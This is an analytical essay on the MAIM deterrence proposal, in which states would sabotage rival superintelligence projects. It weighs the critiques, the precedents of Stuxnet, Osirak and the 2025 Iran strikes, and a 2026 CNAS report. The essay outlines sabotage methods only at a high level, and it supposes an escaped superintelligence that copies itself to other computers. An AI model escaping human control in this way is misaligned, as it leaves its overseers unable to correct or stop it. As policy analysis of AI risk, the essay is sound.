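The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, at the time. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

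A rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that can control it may be able to overpower everyone else, perhaps even states with nuclear weapons. If the rival can't, the escaped system endangers every country. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that a Chinese lab on the verge of superintelligence would threaten American survival "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control". Officials who disagree about whether control is possible could therefore still agree to stop China.

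The saboteur would start secretly. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and then insiders or hackers could corrupt a training run, ideally in a way that looked like a bug. If that failed, the saboteur could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply. Missile strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort, would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

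The threat will deter a rival only if the rival believes that the saboteur can see the project, can damage it, and is willing to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that states already have the means. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have lax security, and powerful states could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years.

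### Prediction or advice?

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that AI powers are already in this situation because each could cripple another's project. They also advise governments to keep it stable by explaining what would provoke them, building data centres away from cities, and finding ways to tell a superintelligence project from a chatbot service.

The advice could be good even if the prediction is wrong, but only the prediction is about what security establishments will do. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that states have enough foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that agencies need little foresight, because their job includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. I find this convincing about preparation,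 but getting a president to order an attack is a much bigger step.

There is little public sign of MAIM in operation. American companies have announced that AI does a growing share of their research, which is an early stage of what MAIM is supposed to deter, and there is no public evidence that China or Russia has sabotaged a training run in response. *Refining MAIM*, an essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of individual opinions, asks why we don't already observe threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Saboteurs may be good at hiding, or they may be waiting for a more dangerous project. But a secret threat doesn't deter anyone, and neither the United States nor China has made a public one.

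### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a dangerous project even though satellites can find a large data centre, because better algorithms can matter as much as more chips. DeepSeek's January 2025 model needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. AI development is also spread across many labs and sites, so a spy agency could watch the wrong one.

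An agency might miss a real breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a dangerous project, and attack. Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each side tries to strike first because it fears the other is about to. Spying adds to the tension because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can usually steal the rival's methods too.

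Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this, but say that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their advice, but it doesn't support the prediction that states would sabotage a dangerous project, because poor visibility makes a timely, well-aimed attack less likely regardless of what causes the danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that states can see more of each other's AI projects, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI points out that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can already tell when the rival has crossed it, and the inspections were meant to provide that information.

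The line is also hard to place. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. But companies automate their research gradually, and each step may seem too small to justify a war. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the last stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if it turned out to be faster.

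They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. But a blackout in Chicago would be obvious, whereas AI's effect on research is hard to measure. Even with Anthropic's help, METR couldn't say exactly how much AI had sped up the company's research, and a foreign agency would be guessing from stolen emails.

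### What did Stuxnet, Osirak and the Iran strikes achieve?

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, so three well-known attacks on nuclear programmes offer a reasonable test. In June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, later made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin until they broke. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites.

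| Attack | Longer estimates of the delay | Shorter estimates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | 18 months to two years, according to Obama administration officials | Little or none, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising | Iran had about twice as many centrifuges by 2013 |
| Osirak, 1981 | Ten years or more, since Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 | None, and possibly a speed-up | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
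| Iran, June 2025 | One to two years, according to the Pentagon | A few months, according to an early US military intelligence assessment | Inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium |

The dispute about Osirak is the most awkward for MAIM. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who worked from Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq's weapons effort lacked direction until the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to fund it properly and hide it. Israel's defenders answer that the raid closed off the quickest route to plutonium. Both could be right, in which case Israel gained several years but then faced a hidden programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme.

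The 2025 strikes may have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but they did not resolve the dispute over it, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later.

AI projects are easier to damage than Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, but they may recover faster. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after sabotage they can go back to the last good one. MIRI says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of a lab's chips, and progress were proportional to the number of chips, a project due to finish in 180 days would take 202. Bombing every large data centre in a country would delay a project far longer, but would leave the researchers and the copies of the model.

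In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the prospect of sabotage would deter a government from starting a project, because a state that gives up its project to avoid an attack loses the same thing it would have lost in the attack. In an invented example where a state gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 10 if its project is wrecked, trying is worthwhile unless the saboteurs have at least a 91% chance of stopping it. A 50% chance would be enough to deter the state if the saboteurs also did 90 worth of damage to the rest of the country whenever they stopped the project, but threatening that damage would mean threatening war.

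Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. This is plausible, but slowing a project down falls far short of blocking it.

Another problem is that MAIM works best if labs stay vulnerable, but every government wants to keep thieves and terrorists away from its models. The same guards and firewalls keep out saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid fortifying labs in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

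### Attacking a country that can hit back

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Iraq was already fighting Iran when Israel struck it in 1981, and it did not retaliate for ten years. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, but its direct reply to the American bombing was a volley at a US air base in Qatar, with advance warning. China, by contrast, has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and missiles that can reach any American city.

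The United States once considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about stopping it, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the next month. Part of the reason was that some officials expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little, and few people would say that of superintelligence. Even so, an attack would be much riskier today, because China now has nuclear weapons. In 1964 it had none before the test, while the United States had thousands.

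A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, since states have tolerated a lot of hacking, but it is also the kind of attack most likely to achieve only a delay. The MAIM ladder therefore lacks a middle step. A president would readily approve the milder measures, which might not work, but would be terrified to approve those that might.

Only a very frightened president would order strikes on a Chinese AI project. Strikes could look like the safer choice if American intelligence were sure that the system would escape within days. But intelligence is rarely that good, and by then the system might already have copied itself to computers elsewhere, leaving no useful target.

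### Stokes's proposal

Some people close to government want to plan for this anyway. Jacob Stokes, a national security staffer in the Obama administration, is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. His CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its summary recommends a simulation in which officials would work out when and how to halt a Chinese AGI project.

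A week later he said at an online event that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The report's options range from diplomacy and spying to preventive strikes on data centres. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026).

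Stokes's proposal was less warlike than the headlines made it sound. He was asking officials to think about strikes, and planners think about many wars that never happen. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He also wants diplomatic channels with China, and doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant.

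William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told reporters that attacking data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". In China Hu Xijin, a former editor of a state-run newspaper, threatened missile attacks on the American mainland in return, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet SETN. Hu holds no office and is known for bluster, but an American president would have to assume that some officials in Beijing agree with him.

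Data centres have become military targets. The Star reports that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The bombing shows that such attacks are feasible, but it is weak evidence about MAIM because it was part of a wider war and not an attempt to stop an AI project. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of data centres as a strategic choice and no longer just a commercial one.

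No serving American or British official seems to have publicly proposed attacking a foreign AI project. The two governments most likely to attack each other's projects spent the autumn setting up a hotline.

### Afraid of losing, or of losing control?

A government ready to bomb a Chinese lab might still let an American one carry on with the same research. Sabotage is a natural move in a race. In the simplest version of Root's model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but the stable outcome is that each sabotages the other, even if neither worries about losing control of the technology.

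Stokes's report lists large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China, yet it advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That advice is sensible if the worry is Chinese power, but someone who thought the system was uncontrollable wouldn't want a copy.

The usefulness of a delay also depends on whether a government fears a rival building superintelligence first or fears anyone building it at all. If China were three months ahead of the United States, setting its project back by six months would put the United States in front. In the second case, the same delay would only postpone the problem, unless researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

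Hendrycks and colleagues also think that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, so they don't rely on governments being careful at home. In their scheme, Washington and Beijing each hold back because they fear sabotage by the other. If each could reliably stop the other, nobody would get superintelligence, even though neither had wanted to give it up. Tegmark's conclusion would then be correct, but not for the reasons he gives.

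For that to happen, both sides would need to be good at sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's project and enough ability to damage it. Arnold thinks American labs are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, because China is a closed society whose leading firms work closely with the state. If he is right, China's Ministry of State Security may be the agency best placed to stop an uncontrollable American superintelligence.
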